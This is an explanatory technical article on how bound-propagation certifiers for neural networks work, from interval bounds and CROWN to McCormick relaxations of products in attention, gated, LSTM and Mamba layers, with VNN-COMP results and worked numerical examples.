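# How far bound-propagation certifiers scale on networks with products, gates and attention

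## What does a bound-propagation certifier compute, and why do ReLU networks suit it?

Neural network verification aims to prove how a trained network behaves on every input in some set, while testing checks only a few of those inputs. A program that attempts such a proof is called a certifier, or verifier. Much of the interest comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network give a wrong answer. An attack program can search for adversarial examples but may miss some, whereas a certifier has to prove that none exist in the set.

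Since 2020 researchers have compared certifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools seem to converge on linear bound propagation, run on graphics processors and combined with branch and bound. Bound propagation replaces each non-linear operation in the network with linear functions that lie above and below it, then propagates these bounds through the layers to bound the output. Branch and bound splits a problem that the certifier cannot prove directly into cases. Researchers developed both techniques mostly on networks whose only non-linear operation is the ReLU, max(0, z). Gated layers and attention also multiply signals by one another, and both techniques do much worse on those products.

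### The problem, and two kinds of answer

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) defines the certifier's task as proving that h(x) > 0 for every input x in a perturbation set C. Here h(x) is a single number, computed from the output f(x) of the network f, that is positive when the output is acceptable. For a classifier, which picks the class with the highest score, h(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. C usually contains every input that can be made by changing each coordinate of one example x₀, such as a photograph, by at most ε. This box is the infinity-norm ball of radius ε around x₀.

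The exact minimum of h over C would show whether the property holds, but finding it is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and exact solvers can take time exponential in the number of neurons. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) noted in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that Reluplex, an early exact solver, could need several hours for one example on a network with 300 neurons.

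An incomplete certifier computes a number L that is guaranteed to be no larger than the true minimum of h. If L is positive, the property holds. If L is negative, the true minimum may lie on either side of zero, so the certifier can conclude nothing. A complete certifier, given enough time, always proves or disproves the property. Both kinds have to be sound, which means that they never report a false property as proved. To enforce this, VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Nearly all of these tools compute with rounded numbers, so their soundness holds only up to rounding error, as LeCates and Wu (2026) acknowledge of their own program and its rivals in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*.

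### Interval bounds

The simplest way to get a valid L is to compute a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer from the input to the output. In a linear layer, the lower bound of a weighted sum uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. A ReLU maps an input range [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole computation takes one forward pass through the network.

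These interval bounds are sound and take little compute, but on most networks they are wide because they don't record how neurons' values depend on each other. For example, a small ReLU network can compute the absolute value function as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If x ranges over [−1, 1], each ReLU has the output range [0, 1], and adding the two ranges gives [0, 2]. The true range is [0, 1], because the sum could reach 2 only if x equaled 1 and −1 at once. In a deep network, the excess width from one layer feeds into the next and grows.

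Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that if training penalises wide intervals, the network adapts until its interval bounds become tight. Certifying an existing network without retraining it requires a certifier that computes better bounds.

### The backward pass

Zhang and colleagues introduced CROWN, the method that most current tools build on. DeepPoly, from another group, amounts to the same analysis. CROWN carries a linear expression backward from the output, whereas interval bound propagation carries numbers forward. At every stage, CROWN maintains a lower bound of the form h(x) ≥ A·v + c, where v is the list of values at some layer, A is a list of coefficients and c is a constant.

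1. At the output, the statement is h ≥ 1·h + 0, which is trivially true and exact.
2. At a linear layer v = Wz + b, the certifier substitutes the formula for v. The coefficients become AW and the constant becomes c + A·b. Nothing is lost.
3. At a non-linear layer, each value v_j = σ(z_j) lies between a lower line and an upper line in z_j. If the coefficient A_j is positive, the certifier replaces v_j with its lower line, and if A_j is negative, with its upper line. Either choice can only make the right-hand side smaller, so the inequality survives.
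4. At the input, the statement reads h(x) ≥ A·x + c for every x in C. A linear function over a box reaches its minimum when each coordinate moves the full ε against the sign of its coefficient, so the lower bound is L = A·x₀ − ε(|A₁| + … + |A_d|) + c, where d is the number of input coordinates.

An upper bound on the output comes from the same procedure with the two lines swapped in step 3.

Step 3 introduces all the error. The bounds are tighter than interval bounds because the certifier takes a range only at step 4, after every path from the input to the output has contributed to the same coefficients A and contributions of opposite sign have cancelled.

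The lines in step 3 must be valid over the range of inputs the neuron can receive, so the certifier must first find that range, called the neuron's intermediate bounds. It can do this by treating the neuron as the output and running a backward pass, one layer after another. These passes take most of the computing time. For m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues give a total running time on the order of m²n³, against mn³ for the last pass alone. Even so, in 2018 they could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

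Current programs save some of that work. LeCates and Wu's tool, Luna, first computes interval bounds, which are enough to identify many neurons that are linear over the whole perturbation set. It then runs backward passes for the layers that still contain neurons not yet shown to be linear, skipping the first linear layer, for which intervals are exact. It ends with a pass from the output.

### What happens at a ReLU

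Suppose the intermediate bounds place a neuron's input z in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes z through unchanged, and both bounding lines are z. If u ≤ 0, the output is always zero, and both lines are zero. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the certifier represents it exactly. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs a linear relaxation.

For an unstable neuron the best upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and has the formula u(z − l)/(u − l). It touches the ReLU at both ends and is furthest from it at the kink, z = 0, where the gap is

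−ul/(u − l).

The gap is 1/2 on [−1, 1] but only about 0.09 on [−0.1, 1], because a nearly stable neuron has a nearly exact relaxation. Halving both l and u also halves the gap. This is why tools use so much computation to tighten intermediate bounds, which shrinks the gap at each unstable neuron and makes some unstable neurons stable.

Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a lower bound on the ReLU, since it lies at or below z when z is positive and at or below zero when z is negative. For CROWN, Zhang and colleagues chose the slope that minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. That area is αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2, which is smallest at α = 1 when u is at least as large as |l|, and at α = 0 otherwise. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper line. The adaptive choice increased the perturbation radius that CROWN could certify by up to 26% on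 the same networks.

For the earlier absolute value example, linear bounds give the exact range, [0, 1], where intervals gave [0, 2]. The two neurons have inputs x and −x, both in [−1, 1]. Their upper lines, (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2, sum to 1 because the x terms cancel. Their lower lines, at slope 1, are x and −x, which sum to 0. Neither ReLU has an exact relaxation here, since each upper line is off by 1/2 at x = 0. The range is still exact because the upper lines match the ReLUs at x = ±1, where |x| is largest, and the lower lines match them at x = 0, where |x| is smallest.

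### Choosing the slopes

The best slope for a neuron depends on what the rest of the network does with its output, but the area rule considers each neuron separately, so it can give a loose bound. For example, 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a true minimum of 0 on [−1, 1]. Slope 1 for both neurons gives the lower bound 2x − x = x, and so L = −1. Slopes of 1/2 and 1 give x − x = 0, which is exact. Interval bounds also give 0 here, so a linear bound with a poor slope can be worse than the crudest method.

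Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, let the certifier search for the slopes, a method called α-CROWN. Every α in [0, 1] gives a sound bound, so the program can raise L by gradient ascent on all the slopes and stop after any step with a valid bound. An older approach hands the relaxed network to a linear-programming solver, which keeps the intermediate bounds fixed. With those bounds fixed, the best slopes only match the linear program's answer, but α-CROWN can beat it by also optimising the slopes used to compute the intermediate bounds. The computation is mostly matrix products, which graphics processors do quickly. In LeCates and Wu's 2026 comparison, with 20 optimisation steps, Luna averaged about 13 seconds per case on image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, using one graphics processor.

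Better slopes can tighten the bound only up to a limit, though. The tightest convex region around a single unstable ReLU is a triangle, bounded above by one line and below by the lines 0 and z. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 processor-years to compute the best bound that any method can reach if it relaxes each neuron separately in this way. It was only slightly better than the bound from a method that needs much less computation. The smallest perturbation that an attack could find was still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the radius they could certify. Some of that gap may exist because the attack missed smaller perturbations, but the experiment suggests that faster or better optimisation over the same triangles is unlikely to close it.

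### Splitting at zero

The certifier can get past this limit by splitting the problem into cases. A ReLU is linear on each side of 0, so if the certifier considers the inputs in C with z ≥ 0 separately from those with z < 0, the neuron equals z in the first case and 0 in the second, and the gap −ul/(u − l) disappears. The certifier bounds each case separately, and the smaller of the two bounds is valid for all of C. Any case with a positive bound is proved. In the others, the certifier splits another unstable neuron, and it repeats this until every case is proved or one yields a counterexample.

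The ramp h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/2) + 0.1 on [−1, 1] shows the effect. It is flat at 0.1, rises between 0 and 1/2, and is flat again, so its minimum is 0.1 and the property h > 0 holds. The second neuron has its input in [−1.5, 0.5] and the upper line (x + 1)/4. The lower bound is then αx − (x + 1)/4 + 0.1, and even the best slope, α = 1/4, gives only −0.15, so no choice of slope proves the property. Splitting the first neuron at 0 gives two cases. For x ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals x, the second neuron's input range shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5], and its upper line becomes x/2, so h(x) ≥ x/2 + 0.1 ≥ 0.1. For x < 0, the first ReLU is 0 and the second neuron is stable and off, so h(x) is exactly 0.1. This one split proves the property. The certifier never split the second neuron, but its relaxation became tighter in both cases because its intermediate bounds did.

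In that example the split neuron reads the input directly, so the condition x ≥ 0 just makes the box smaller. Deeper in a network, the condition applies to an internal value, and the plain backward pass cannot take it into account. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a ReLU with input x + y, with x and y in [−1, 1]. Bound propagation puts that input in [−2, 2] and cannot use a condition such as x − y ≥ 0 from splitting another neuron. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on systems controlled by neural networks, also warns that naive splits may fail to tighten linear bounds for this reason.

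Wang and colleagues' remedy, in the case z ≥ 0, is to add −βz with β ≥ 0 to the right-hand side of h ≥ A·v + c. This term is never positive in that case, so the inequality still holds there. Adding it also changes the coefficient on z, and a good β raises the final minimum as a result. The certifier optimises the β values together with the slopes. On standard benchmarks, this made the whole search up to a thousand times faster than searches that call a linear-programming solver for every case.

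If the certifier splits every unstable neuron, each case is a linear problem and no relaxation remains, which makes a complete method possible for ReLU networks. But k unstable neurons can produce 2^k cases, so the method depends on finishing long before it has split them all. Some cases are also empty because their conditions contradict each other. Xu and colleagues showed that bound propagation alone may fail to detect this and never resolve such a case, so they check with a linear-programming solver, but only when necessary.

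α,β-CROWN, the tool that combines these methods, decided all 186 cases on the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks at VNN-COMP 2025, with a limit of 116 seconds each. It also decided 175 of 200 on an image classifier with 3.6 million parameters, a set from which its developers had removed the images that plain CROWN could already prove, and all 18 on VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, although in some of those 18 the perturbation touches a single pixel. In 2026 it came first again, in a field of 13 tools, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

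## Why is a product of two signals harder to bound than a ReLU?

A ReLU network multiplies signals only by fixed weights. If the weight is 3 and the signal is z, the result 3z is a linear function of z, and the backward pass substitutes it without error. Gates and attention multiply two signals that both vary. A gate multiplies one signal by another computed from the same input, usually to let some values through and suppress others. Attention is the central operation of transformers, the networks behind current language models. It scores how relevant one word is to another by multiplying two lists of numbers, the query and the key, entry by entry and adding up the results. Both lists depend on the input text. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, called this kind of operation cross-nonlinearity and observed that feed-forward networks do not have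 it.

The product xy is linear in x when y is fixed, and linear in y when x is fixed. When both vary, the surface z = xy is a saddle. It curves upwards in directions where x and y increase together, and downwards in directions where one increases and the other decreases. No plane matches the saddle, so a certifier needs one plane below it and another above it.

### Four planes around a product

Suppose the intermediate bounds place x in [x_l, x_u] and y in [y_l, y_u]. Then x − x_l and y − y_l are never negative, and neither is their product:

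(x − x_l)(y − y_l) ≥ 0.

Multiplying out and moving everything except xy to the right gives

xy ≥ y_l·x + x_l·y − x_l·y_l.

The four interval ends are fixed numbers, so the right-hand side is a plane that the certifier can substitute for the product during the backward pass. The other three pairs of non-negative factors give three more planes.

| Side | Plane | Gap between plane and product |
|---|---|---|
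| Lower | y_l·x + x_l·y − x_l·y_l | (x − x_l)(y − y_l) |
| Lower | y_u·x + x_u·y − x_u·y_u | (x_u − x)(y_u − y) |
| Upper | y_u·x + x_l·y − x_l·y_u | (x − x_l)(y_u − y) |
| Upper | y_l·x + x_u·y − x_u·y_l | (x_u − x)(y − y_l) |

These are the McCormick planes, a standard tool in optimisation. *Learning to Design Convex Relaxations for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) lists them as the usual replacement for a product of two variables.

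The derivation also gives the exact gap, because the gap is the expression it started from. The first lower plane touches the product wherever x = x_l or y = y_l. It is furthest away at the opposite corner of the box, where the gap is

(x_u − x_l)(y_u − y_l).

The largest gap between a bounding plane and the true product equals the product of the two interval widths. Suppose a gate value g between 0.4 and 0.6 multiplies a signal s between 1 and 3. The first lower plane is g + 0.4s − 0.4. At g = 0.6 and s = 3, the true product is 1.8 and the plane gives 1.4, so the gap is 0.4, which is the product of the widths 0.2 and 2. If one factor is a fixed weight, its interval has width zero and the bound is exact, as in the linear case.

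These planes give the tightest bounds possible from the two intervals alone. The difference between xy and any plane is linear along each axis, so its minimum over the box is at a corner. A plane that lies below the product at all four corners therefore lies below it everywhere, and the four McCormick planes together enclose the smallest convex region that contains the surface. In the same 2020 paper, Shi and colleagues proved that no single bounding plane leaves less volume between itself and the product than these do. A tighter bound needs narrower intervals or information beyond them.

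### How the gap grows with the ranges

The upper line's gap at an unstable ReLU, −ul/(u − l), is at most a quarter of the width u − l, with equality when l = −u. The lower line's gap can be larger, up to half the width with CROWN's choice between 0 and z. Both gaps grow in proportion to the width, whereas the product's gap grows with the product of two widths. The table compares the worst cases when every range has the same width w.

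| Width w | ReLU, upper line (w/4) | ReLU, lower line (w/2) | Product, one McCormick plane (w²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 16 |

A product is easier to relax than a ReLU when the input ranges are narrow, and much harder when they are wide. The exact width at which this changes means little, because it depends on the units of the signals and the weights in the next layer. It is fairer to compare the gap with the output range. An unstable ReLU with an input range of width w centred on zero has an output range of w/2 and an upper gap of w/4, so the gap is half the output range however small w is. For a product xy, where x varies by up to r either side of 2 and y by up to r either side of 3, the output range is 10r and the worst gap of one plane is 4r². The gap is therefore 0.4% of the output range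 at r = 0.01 and 40% at r = 1.

Even a small input perturbation can lead to wide ranges inside the network, because ranges tend to widen from layer to layer. Some of that widening comes from loose bounds rather than from the values the network can actually take. If this makes both factors of a product look twice as wide as they are, the product's gap is four times as large, while a ReLU's gap would only double. The wider result then becomes a factor in a later product. A certifier can therefore be accurate at one perturbation radius and return a bound too wide to prove anything at a radius only a few times larger.

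### Choosing between the planes

A product has two lower planes over its box, and at each point the higher one is the better bound. Using both would reduce the worst gap from the full area of the box to a quarter of it, at the centre. But taking the higher plane at each point gives a folded surface, and the backward pass can carry only linear expressions. To keep both planes, the certifier would need a separate expression for each. Each further product would double the number of expressions, so 40 products would give about a trillion. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, rejected this option for the same reason. They instead wrote the fold as a ReLU and then relaxed the ReLU.

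The usual solution is a weighted mix. If two planes both lie below the product, so does any average of them. With a weight α between 0 and 1 on the first lower plane, the bound is

xy ≥ (α·y_l + (1 − α)·y_u)·x + (α·x_l + (1 − α)·x_u)·y − α·x_l·y_l − (1 − α)·x_u·y_u,

and its gap is

α(x − x_l)(y − y_l) + (1 − α)(x_u − x)(y_u − y).

The upper bound is a similar mix with its own weight. The gap is largest at one of two opposite corners, where it equals α or 1 − α times the area of the box. With α = 1/2, the worst gap is half the area. At the centre of the box the gap is a quarter of the area for every α, so changing α shifts error between the corners but does not reduce it there.

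The even mix also has a simple interpretation. Write x₀ and y₀ for the midpoints of the two intervals, r_x and r_y for their half-widths, and dx and dy for the distances from the midpoints. Then

xy = x₀y₀ + y₀·dx + x₀·dy + dx·dy.

The first three terms are linear, and the even mix reproduces them exactly. It replaces only the last term, dx·dy, with its lowest possible value, −r_x·r_y, so all of the error comes from that term.

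CROWN's area rule for ReLU slopes can't be used to choose α for a product, because the average gap over the box is a quarter of the box's area for every α. Shi and colleagues noticed this tie in 2020 and always took the first plane on each side. In their later work on branch and bound, they pointed out that the best plane for one product need not be the best for the network's output, and they let the certifier tune α separately for each product and each side, as α-CROWN does with ReLU slopes. With the intervals fixed, this tuning can at best match a linear program that keeps all four planes. It can recover what a poor choice of plane lost, but it can't make the bound tighter than the four planes allow.

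### When both factors come from the same input

McCormick planes have to hold for every pair (x, y) in the box. When x and y come from the same input, many of those pairs never occur. The extreme case is x·x with x in [−1, 1], computed by a layer that multiplies two copies of one signal. The true minimum is 0. The two lower planes become −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1, and substituting y = x gives these results:

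1. The first plane alone becomes −2x − 1, which falls to −3 at x = 1. The second becomes 2x − 1, which falls to −3 at x = −1.
2. A mix with weight α becomes (2 − 4α)x − 1, with minimum −1 − |2 − 4α|. The even mix is the best of these and gives −1.
3. Interval bounds multiply the range [−1, 1] by itself and also give −1.

So a certifier that always takes the first plane does worse here than interval bounds, and one that tunes α perfectly only matches them. Better tuning can't help, because any lower plane that is valid on the whole box must be at or below −1 at the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where the product is −1. The plane is therefore at most −1 at the centre, x = y = 0, which is halfway between those corners. That pair does occur, and its true product is 0.

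The backward pass uses the equality of the two factors only in the linear terms, where the x and y coefficients cancel in the even mix. The term dx·dy is now dx², which is never negative, but the certifier still subtracts r_x·r_y = 1 for it.

A certifier with a separate rule for squares avoids the problem. The graph of x² bends upwards, so every tangent to it is a valid lower bound. The tangent at a point d is 2dx − d². When the range includes zero, the 2020 paper by Shi and colleagues takes the tangent at d = 0, which is the constant 0 and gives the true minimum. The lower McCormick planes for x·x are the tangents at the two ends of the range, and the tangent at −1 gives the −3 because it falls to that value at x = 1. For squares, *Learning to Design Convex Relaxations for Nonconvex Optimization* uses the tangents at the two ends, a straight line joining the curve's endpoints as the upper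 bound, and a further constraint that covers the tangents in between.

Rewriting x·x as a square is easy because the two factors are identical. The product x(1 − x) on [0, 1] is slightly harder. Its maximum is 1/4, but if the certifier treats 1 − x as an unrelated signal in [0, 1], interval bounds give an upper bound of 1, and the best mix of the two upper planes gives 1/2. A rule for this case would also be easy to write. In a trained gate, though, each factor is a different non-linear function of hundreds of shared inputs. The factors may be strongly related, weakly related or nearly independent, and the certifier builds the planes from their two intervals alone.

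### A product has no stable state

A stable ReLU needs no split, and an unstable one becomes exact after a single split at zero. The relaxation of a product xy is exact only if the range of x or y has zero width, so adding a condition such as x ≥ 0 still leaves a curved surface to bound, though a smaller one.

The worst gap of a plane equals the area of its box. Splitting x at the midpoint of its range therefore halves the worst gap in each case, and splitting y as well reduces it to a quarter, with four cases. If k smaller boxes cover the original one, at least one of them has 1/k of the original area or more, so making the worst gap of a single product 100 times smaller takes at least 100 cases. Two cases are enough to remove a ReLU's gap entirely. The number of cases grows quickly when a network has many such products, which accounts for much of the computation in branch and bound on these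 networks.

Sometimes one split is enough to prove the property. Splitting x·x on [−1, 1] at zero narrows both factors together. The first lower plane is then the constant 0 for x in [0, 1], and the second is the constant 0 for x in [−1, 0], so both cases give the true minimum, though the relaxation is still inexact. The certifier has to choose where to split a product, whereas the only sensible point for a ReLU is zero. It also has to choose which factor to split. As Shi and colleagues noted in their branch-and-bound paper, a factor may feed several other non-linear operations, so splitting it affects those as well.

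### Relaxing several operations together

All of these losses come from relaxing each product separately, using only two intervals. A certifier could instead relax several operations jointly, so that the relaxation accounts for relations between signals. Joint relaxation does help on ReLU networks, though Salman and colleagues left it outside the framework whose limit they measured.

A multi-neuron relaxation puts linear constraints on the inputs and outputs of several neurons at once. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives the example max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on [0, 1]². The triangle relaxation of the single ReLU gives an upper bound of 1.5. A relaxation that also accounts for how the ReLU's input relates to x₂ gives the exact maximum, 1.

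Another approach adds cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that every real run of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed how to include any such inequality in bound propagation, even one that links neurons in distant layers. The method solved every case in one standard benchmark of ReLU networks, averaging under 5 seconds per case, and on a harder benchmark it proved twice as many cases as the winner of the 2021 competition.

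Those cuts do not carry over directly to products. They come from a solver for an integer program, in which a variable equal to 0 or 1 records whether each unstable ReLU is on. Many of the strongest cuts depend on that variable having no values in between, and a product has no such variable. Bound propagation could still use a cut about a product, but somebody has to find a useful one. In the x·x example, adding the constraint x = y to both lower planes leaves the bound at −1, because the point x = y = 0 with a product of −1 still satisfies every constraint. A new inequality on the product that uses the relation between the factors, such as xy ≥ 0, does help.

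Semidefinite relaxations generate inequalities of this kind systematically. Let W stand for the unknown value of x². For every number d, (x − d)² cannot be negative, so W ≥ 2dx − d². These inequalities give all the tangents to the square. With many signals, the relaxation has one variable for each pairwise product and arranges these variables in a table called a moment matrix. It requires the square of any weighted sum of the signals, computed from the table, to be nonnegative. A relation between the factors of one product can therefore constrain the value of another.

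Bounding products jointly can give a much tighter result when a layer adds up many of them. Take a query and a key with 64 entries each, and let each list move by a total Euclidean distance of at most ρ. The linear terms can be handled exactly, which leaves a sum of 64 terms of the form dx·dy. That sum is at most ρ², because if one entry moves by ρ, the others in its list cannot move at all. A certifier that relaxes each product separately lets every entry move by ρ, so its bound is 64ρ². The size of this gap depends on the shape of the set over which the factors vary. If each entry could move by ρ independently of the rest, 64ρ² would be the true maximum and joint treatment would gain nothing.

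*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves this effect in general. After removing the linear part of a function, any method that relaxes one operation at a time bounds the rest by the sum of the operations' separate worst cases, while the true maximum is their joint worst case. For a product, the separate term is the product of the half-widths, r_x·r_y, by the same argument about opposite corners as in the x·x example. Within one layer, no choice of slopes changes this term. In Ataei's examples, the largest ratio between the summed and joint worst cases comes from layer normalisation, which rescales each token's signal by its spread. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the signal has 768 entries, and treating them one at a time overestimates the curved part of the variance by a factor of 767.

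Ataei then tested a joint relaxation on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, the parallel units that compute attention. Its bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Ataei interprets the theorem as explaining this advantage, but the theorem does not prove it, because a head's output also has a linear part. The result is still good evidence that much of the looseness on attention comes from the method rather than the model.

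The joint relaxation is slow to compute. With every token perturbed, the median time for one head and one output direction on four processor threads was 22 seconds when the head attended to 5 tokens, 115 seconds for 9 and 382 seconds for 13. Ataei describes a weaker version whose size grows only linearly with the number of tokens, but did not measure how much accuracy it loses. Joint treatment can be fast in some settings. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) starts from the linear bound that α-CROWN finds for a box and raises its constant term, using the fact that the inputs lie in a Euclidean ball inside the box. It is built into α-CROWN, so the certifier can tune the new parameter together with the slopes. A similar bound for products would be valuable, but SDP-CROWN was developed for ReLU layers.

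Ataei proved that finding the exact worst case for one attention head is NP-hard with only two tokens, if both vary within boxes and one of them supplies the query. The problem is hard because choosing the corner of each box that maximises a sum of products can encode the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Once the score can move by a moderate amount, no efficient method, however good its relaxation, can come within 0.5% of the output's range on every such head, unless P = NP. If the query is fixed, the scores are linear in the keys, and Ataei's program finds the exact worst case in a median of 0.13 seconds. Both problems include the softmax, which turns scores into attention weights, so the difficulty comes from multiplying two varying signals. Exact verification is also hard for ReLU networks, so this result alone does not show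 that either kind of network is harder to verify.

Mao and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks, any relaxation that treats layers one at a time can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount, even if it is the best possible for each layer. The same holds for relaxations that cover any fixed fraction of the layers short of all of them, and for networks with sigmoid or tanh activations. Their theorems are not about products, but the same mechanism causes errors there too. Suppose a first layer outputs the pair (x, x²) for x in [−1, 1], and a second layer squares the first number and subtracts the result from the second number. The output is always 0. But the pairs lie on a curve, and any convex region that contains the curve also contains the point (0, 1), where the second layer would output 1. No layer-by-layer convex relaxation can therefore prove an upper bound below 1.

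Joint relaxations may be most useful inside branch and bound. Mao and colleagues showed that, for ReLU networks split in the worst order, the best layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more cases than a single-neuron relaxation, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer.

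## How do certifiers bound the gates in recurrent and gated feed-forward layers?

A gate's multiplier usually comes from the sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), whose values lie between 0 and 1. The certifier must therefore bound two non-linear operations, the sigmoid and the product. It can relax them one after the other, or treat them as a single function of two variables and bound that function with planes. Researchers developed both strategies on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state from each step to the next.

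### Where the products are

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, was for years the most common recurrent network. At step t, each of its memory cells computes four linear functions of the current item and the previous step's outputs, here called f, i, g and o. It then updates its memory c and its output h:

c_t = sigmoid(f)·c_{t−1} + sigmoid(i)·tanh(g)

h_t = sigmoid(o)·tanh(c_t)

Tanh has the same S shape as the sigmoid but ranges from −1 to 1. The first gate sets how much old memory the cell keeps, the second how much new content it writes, and the third how much of the memory it passes on.

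A gated linear unit (GLU) has no memory. It multiplies a by sigmoid(z), where a and z are two linear functions of its input. SwiGLU, the variant used in many current language models, replaces sigmoid(z) with SiLU(z) = z·sigmoid(z).

State-space models are recurrent networks whose state follows a linear update. In older ones, such as S4, training fixes the coefficients of that update, so the backward pass carries bounds through it without error. Mamba computes most of the coefficients from the input, as Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, set out. For one number h in Mamba's state, the update is

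h_t = A_t·h_{t−1} + (1 − A_t)·q_t, where A_t = exp(−λΔ_t).

Here λ is a fixed positive number, and the timescale Δ_t depends on the input. The value q_t equals B_t·u_t/λ, where u_t is the processed input and B_t is a coefficient that also depends on the input. The layer then multiplies h_t by another input-dependent coefficient, C_t, sums the results into a signal y_t, and multiplies y_t by a SiLU gate.

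The table marks which factors vary when the perturbation starts at step s and earlier items stay fixed.

| Layer | Product | Do both factors vary? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | sigmoid(f)·c_{t−1} | From step s + 1 |
| LSTM | sigmoid(i)·tanh(g) | From step s |
| LSTM | sigmoid(o)·tanh(c_t) | From step s |
| GLU | a·sigmoid(z) | Always |
| SwiGLU | a·SiLU(z) | Always |
| Mamba | A_t·h_{t−1} | From step s + 1 |
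| Mamba | B_t·u_t, (1 − A_t)·q_t and C_t·h_t | From step s |
| Mamba | y_t·SiLU(g_t) | From step s |

An LSTM has three such products per memory cell at each step. A small Mamba block, with 128 channels and 16 state numbers per channel, has more than 8,000 products per step.

### One relaxation at a time, or a joint fit

Take sigmoid(x)·y with x and y both in [−1, 1]. Step by step, the certifier first bounds the gate value g = sigmoid(x), which lies between 0.269 and 0.731. It then puts a McCormick plane under g·y, such as

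g·y ≥ −g + 0.269y + 0.269.

The interval widths are 0.462 and 2, so this plane can be off by up to 0.924. The certifier must also replace g with a line in x. Because g has a negative coefficient, the line must lie above the sigmoid, and the best one, 0.505 + 0.236x, exceeds it by at most 0.009. The two errors add up to a worst gap of 0.934 at x = y = 1, and nearly all of it comes from the product.

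Averaging the two lower planes gives 0.5y − 0.231. The coefficient on g is now zero, so the sigmoid's relaxation is no longer needed, and the worst gap falls to 0.462. The average gap over the box is 0.231.

The joint strategy chooses p, q and r so that the plane px + qy + r lies below sigmoid(x)·y over the whole box. On this box, it can't improve the average gap. A plane's height at the centre is the mean of its heights at the corners (−1, 1) and (1, −1), where the function equals 0.269 and −0.731, so a valid plane is at most −0.231 at the centre. The centre height is also the plane's average over the box. The function averages zero there, so every valid plane has an average gap of at least 0.231.

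For sigmoid(x)·tanh(y), the step-by-step method combines three relaxations, and the joint fit is somewhat tighter. On the same box, the best joint plane has an average gap of 0.176, compared with 0.194 for the best step-by-step plane.

The gain is larger when both factors depend on the same variable. SiLU(z) = z·sigmoid(z) is convex on [−1, 1], so its tangent at zero, z/2, is a valid lower bound there. A certifier that treats z and sigmoid(z) as unrelated gets only z/2 − 0.231 from the even mix. A separate rule for SiLU therefore helps in a SwiGLU layer, even if the certifier relaxes the outer product a·SiLU(z) separately.

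### LSTM certifiers from 2019 to 2023

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) was the first certifier with guarantees for LSTMs. It carries linear bounds backward as CROWN does, and bounds the products sigmoid(x)·y and sigmoid(x)·tanh(y) with planes in x and y. No simple formula gives the best planes, so POPQORN searches for them by gradient descent, separately for each product. On a server with 16 GPUs, certifying 1,000 inputs took about 4 hours for LSTMs with 4 time steps and a day for LSTMs with 14.

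PROVER, which Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced a year later, replaced that search with a cheaper procedure:

1. It samples 100 points in the box and solves a small linear program for the plane that lies below the function at all of them with the least total gap.
2. The plane may still cross the function between the sampled points. The largest crossing can occur only at a corner or where certain derivatives vanish, and those places are the roots of simple equations. PROVER checks them all and lowers the plane by the largest violation, which makes it sound.
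3. It repeats the sampling on the four triangles that the box's diagonals cut out, which gives five valid planes for each product and each side.
4. It mixes the five planes with weights that gradient descent tunes to raise the final bound on the network's output, much as α-CROWN tunes ReLU slopes.

In a small example by Ryou and colleagues, proving the property requires a positive lower bound. Using the single best-fitting plane for each product gave a bound of −0.11, while using tuned mixtures of planes gave 0.01, which proves the property.

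On an LSTM with 32 units that classifies handwritten digits in 7 steps, with only the first step perturbed, POPQORN took an average of 2,160 seconds per example, PROVER with single planes took 65, and PROVER with tuned mixtures took 348. Both versions of PROVER also certified larger perturbations than POPQORN. Tuning made the most difference near the limit of what PROVER could prove. On a two-layer network with every pixel perturbed by up to 0.013, PROVER certified 39% of the images with single planes and 89% with tuned mixtures.

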